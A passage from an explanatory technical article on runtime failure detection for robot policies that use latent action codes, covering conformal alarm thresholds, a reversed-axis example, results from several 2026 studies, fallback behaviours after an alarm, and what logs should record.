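counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 runs and α = 0.05, this is the 381st score. The developer needs at least 19 runs, because with fewer the position falls beyond the end of the list. A new successful run then has at most a 5 per cent chance of setting off an alarm, provided that conditions match those of the recorded runs. The method says nothing about how many failures the check will catch.

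It uses the highest score of a whole run because every step is a chance for a false alarm. In a run of 390 steps, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per step would interrupt 98 per cent of successful runs, if the steps were independent.

### Catching a reversed axis

Suppose a code has two numbers, which in this model happen to follow sideways and forward motion, and τ is 0.3. The decoder's labels came from an arm whose controller treats leftward motion as positive, but the arm in use treats rightward motion as positive. The policy outputs z = (0.8, 0.1), which means mostly rightward motion. Trained on those labels, the decoder outputs a negative sideways command, and the arm moves left. The inverse model infers ẑ = (−0.8, 0.1) from the real frames. The score is 1.6, which is above τ, so the system raises an alarm after one movement.

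If the policy had issued (0.1, 0.8), a mostly forward movement, the inferred code would have been (−0.1, 0.8) and the score only 0.2. The check therefore misses the fault until the robot clearly moves sideways.

The check works here because the inverse model learned from video alone, so the labels with the wrong sign did not affect it. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) describes a related check without that advantage. Its robot policy generates a command together with an imagined future. A separate inverse dynamics model, trained on recorded demonstrations from the same kind of robot, estimates which command would produce the imagined motion, and the system scores how well the two commands agree. This happens before the arm moves, which is a large benefit, but if the demonstrations contain the wrong sign, both commands could be reversed and still agree.

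### What researchers have tested

No published experiment appears to have compared issued codes with re-inferred codes on a running robot, so the detection rate of this exact check is unknown. The closest tested methods predict the effect of real commands.

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds such a check for a simulated household robot. The robot's policy issues 50 commands at a time, about five seconds of movement, and sees no new images until they run out. A separate world model uses the commands to predict the features of the next camera images. Since a brief touch or a blocked view can cause a single mismatch between predicted and actual features, a small network detects mismatches that persist or grow, and conformal calibration sets the threshold.

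To test the check, they pushed objects and the robot's base, shifted its joints, and moved objects during a task. An alarm counted as timely if it came after the disturbance began and early enough for new commands to save the task. The table compares alarm signals with the same target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Its last column gives the median time left to save the task once new commands are ready.

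| Alarm signal | Failures caught in time | False alarms in successful runs | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted effect of the commands | 77.9% | 4.8% | 1.3 s |
| Same check, trained on mismatched commands | 37.9% | 5.1% | 0.4 s |
| Images without the commands | 48.6% | 5.3% | 0.6 s |
| Disagreement among several samples from the policy | 64.8% | 4.9% | 0.9 s |
| Small classifier on the policy's internal features | 68.6% | 5.1% | 1.0 s |

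The check caught 70.4 per cent of failures that arose without a staged disturbance. Harmless changes, such as camera jitter or a different background, raised the false alarm rate to 6.5 per cent. All of these results come from simulation, and the small network learned from examples of failures. When the researchers left one kind of disturbance out of training, the check caught about 8 percentage points fewer failures of that kind.

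Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. If one run in 100 goes wrong, 1,000 runs contain 10 failures and 990 successes. The check catches about 8 of the failures and interrupts about 48 of the successful runs, so only about one alarm in seven is real.

CheckVLA would probably miss the reversed axis. Its world model receives the decoder's command, so if that command is "left" and the arm moves left, the prediction matches the image. Only a check that starts from the code can detect that the command should have been "right". If the cup slips or someone pushes the arm, both kinds of check should raise an alarm. A developer who ran both could narrow down the cause, because an alarm from the code check alone points to a fault in the decoder or the inverse model.

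*VLA-Corrector* (Pan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on a physical arm. A small network predicts how the image features should change after each command, and the score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the predicted and the real change. After several high scores in a row, the system discards the remaining commands and steers the policy's next plan back towards the expected motion. Over 180 trials, successes rose from 100 to 132. The success rate rose most, from 40 to 68 per cent, on tasks in which someone moved the objects during the attempt. Success rates depend on the quality of both the alarm and the correction.

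This design could miss two kinds of decoder fault. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so an arm that moves the right way but twice as far could still get a low mismatch score. The threshold adapts to the median of recent scores, which suits sudden events, but a reversed axis raises every score from the start, so the threshold would rise too. A developer would also need a fixed threshold to catch that fault.

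### Whether the models respond to the action

A check based on prediction can work only if the prediction depends on the action. Apon, Hasan and Rahman (2026), in *Was the Model Given the Right Action?*, tested this dependence on recorded robot runs, using a model that predicts camera images from a robot's movements. They planted 14 faults in how the movements reached the model. Reversing the sign of the movements raised the prediction error most, by 0.513, compared with an error of about 0.14 for correct inputs. Delaying the movements by one step raised the error by only 0.006. Comparing predicted with real images should therefore expose a reversed sign easily but could miss a short delay.

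They also compared how much the predictions changed with different actions and with different random noise. On outdoor recordings, changing the action had 2.25 times as much effect as changing the noise. On indoor recordings of a kind not in the training data, the ratio was 0.90, so a mismatch there is weak evidence about the action. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports a related weakness in robot world models, which are insensitive to failure. Retraining raised the share of failures caught from 53 to 70 per cent, with false alarms at 10 per cent, but the runs used to measure this had been part of the training data.

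A short test at start-up cannot replace continuous checking. Apon and colleagues found a mismatch in the model's released code, which kept using the robot's starting direction as its frame of reference when it should have updated it. The fixed and updated frames agreed on the first movement and diverged later. A daily test that moved the arm along each axis would catch a simple reversal but could miss a fault of this kind.

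### Disagreement and unfamiliar inputs

Other alarms don't require predicting the effect. A developer can train five decoders on the same labelled data from different random starting points and compare their outputs. The decoders should agree on a code that has plenty of labelled examples. If a code has none, three of them might output 2 centimetres down, 9 down and 4 up, and the system would detect the disagreement before the arm moves.

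But decoders that learn from the same data can share its faults. All five would learn the reversed sign. If grips of 5 and 40 newtons looked identical, all five would predict about 22.5 newtons and agree almost perfectly. CheckVLA's tests measured disagreement among samples from one policy, not among decoders. In a quarter of ordinary runs, the policy was confident but the world model gave a high risk score, and those runs accounted for 48 per cent of the failures.

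An alarm can also respond to inputs unlike those in training. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained a world model only on normal runs, including recordings of real two-armed robots handling cables in a data centre. They used both the model's prediction error and its estimate of uncertainty as alarm scores, and report detecting failures 3.8 per cent better than the next-best learned method, with about a twentieth of the trainable parameters. In a simulated task with a T-shaped block, the uncertainty rose when they removed the friction and also when they painted the block orange. A harmless change, such as a new tablecloth, could therefore set off the alarm.

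*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) reduces false alarms by raising an alarm only when a score based on the images and a score based on the actions cross their thresholds at the same time. If each score gave false alarms 5 per cent of the time and caught 80 per cent of failures, and the two were independent, requiring both would reduce false alarms to 0.25 per cent but catch only 64 per cent of failures.

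All these thresholds depend on the conditions in which the developer set them. Ward and colleagues warn that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in operator behavior can make the thresholds misleading. *Foresight* (2026), which tested failure detection on real robots as well as in simulation, has the same limit. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains detectors on deliberately altered scenes because developers usually calibrate them only under the original conditions.

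### Where the check is blind

The check can confirm only the visible part of an effect, so force sensors, joint sensors and thermometers have to cover the rest.

Some errors go undetected because the models learned together. If the inverse model gives clockwise and anticlockwise turns of the wrist the same code, it can't be used to detect a decoder that confuses them, and the forward model can't show the difference in its predictions either. The overlap is greatest in the system by Li and colleagues, where one network serves as both models and a frozen copy of it also produces the codes that the policy learns to predict. Separate training helped in at least one experiment, where Pan and colleagues got 64 per cent success in simulation with a separate monitor and 50 per cent with one trained inside the policy. Joint sensors provide a more independent comparison, since the arm's geometry turns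 their readings into a hand movement without a learned model.

Changes that the agent did not cause can trigger false alarms. Garrido and colleagues show that their codes can represent a person walking into a room. If someone walks in while a robot lifts a cup, the inferred code will describe both events and may differ from the issued one. That alarm is arguably useful, but one caused by a moving curtain is not, and operators who see many such false alarms may switch the check off.

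The check also finishes too late to prevent some harms. If one code covers half a second and the arm moves at half a metre per second, the hand travels 25 centimetres before the first comparison. If the system waits for three high scores in a row to avoid false alarms, the hand travels 75 centimetres. Most of the delay comes from waiting for enough movement to judge, because the comparison itself can be quick. In *When to Trust Imagination* (2026), deciding whether a robot should continue its plan took 0.015 seconds, against 1.9 seconds for running the full model again. *FailureSpot* (2026), which varies its alarm threshold over the course of a run, therefore reports both accuracy and how early the alarm comes.

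### What the robot does after an alarm

CheckVLA responds by having the same policy generate new commands. Rewriting the commands once made 16.9 per cent of the disturbed runs that would have failed succeed, and made 2.8 per cent of those that would have succeeded fail. This approach makes sense when a cup slips, but it can't correct for a faulty decoder because the new codes go through the same decoder.

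Slowing down is often a better first response, because any collision is milder and the hand covers less distance before the next comparison. But a slower arm moves less between two frames, so the inverse model will infer a different code. The system then has to compare frames further apart in time, or the alarm will never clear.

A person can judge cases that the models can't, but needs time to do so. With a median of 1.3 seconds left, few people could look at a screen, understand the scene and answer. Asking a person therefore works only once the robot has reached a state in which it can wait.

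A simple controller, written by hand and tested in advance, can move the robot to a safe position. It sends commands without using codes or the decoder, for example to raise the hand 10 centimetres and hold still. Kim and colleagues describe two kinds of fallback, a learned policy that steers away from failure and a plan designed beforehand. Both bypass a faulty decoder, but they don't help if the fault is in the motor controller, where a reversed vertical axis would make a command to raise the hand push it down. Stopping is safer in that case, so it helps to know which check triggered the alarm.

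Stopping the agent can also cause harm. In the wax experiment by Kim and colleagues, the policy under test held the pan still on the hotplate, which overheated the wax. A gripper that stops while closed on someone's fingers keeps squeezing, a tilted bottle keeps pouring, and a two-legged robot that freezes mid-step falls over. If stopping cuts power to the motors, an arm without brakes drops whatever it holds.

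No single fallback suits all of these. Opening the gripper frees the fingers, but it is the worst choice when the gripper holds a knife above someone's foot. The system should therefore choose a fallback before each movement, while its estimate of the scene still appears reliable, and should not start a movement without one.

### What a log must hold

After an accident, an investigator has to find out which part of the chain went wrong. Four records from the same moment often show this. Suppose a mug stood to the left of the hand and a person stood to the right:

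| Code issued | Command from the decoder | Command sent after the filter | Measured motion | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | Right | Right | Decoder |
| Left | Left | Left | Right | Motor controller or wiring |
| Left | Left | Right | Right | Safety filter |
| Right | Right | Right | Right | Policy |

An investigator with only a log of codes could not tell the first three rows apart. The log also needs the frames that the policy received, to show whether the person was visible. All the records need to share one clock, because an offset of half a second could match a movement with the wrong code.

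The log has to record the codes exactly as issued, because recomputing them later may give different ones. Changing the number format alone changed most of Moto's tokens, so the log should also record the number format, the chip, the exact version of every model and, if the policy samples its codes, the random seed. Alarm thresholds are also specific to a model version. *OA-WAM* (2026), which monitors the predicted positions of objects, calibrates a separate threshold for each saved version of its model on 400 runs with recovery switched off.

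Comparing commands with measured motion can also reveal an undocumented convention, such as which direction counts as positive. Apon and colleagues describe an earlier tool, ActionABI, that recovers such conventions from logs and does not convert the actions when the conventions that fit the log disagree. The log must contain varied movements. If the robot only drove straight ahead, its log could not show whether the system measured direction from its starting heading or its current one.

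Storage limits how much video a developer can keep. The two-armed robots that Ward and colleagues recorded have eight cameras, each producing about 60 colour images of 1280 by 720 pixels a second. Together that is roughly 1.3 gigabytes a second before compression. Codes and commands take only a few kilobytes a second, so a robot can keep those permanently and hold just the last few minutes of video, saving it when an alarm sounds. But the accidents that most need explaining may set off no alarm, so the robot should also save its video after an unexpected contact, or when anyone nearby presses a button.
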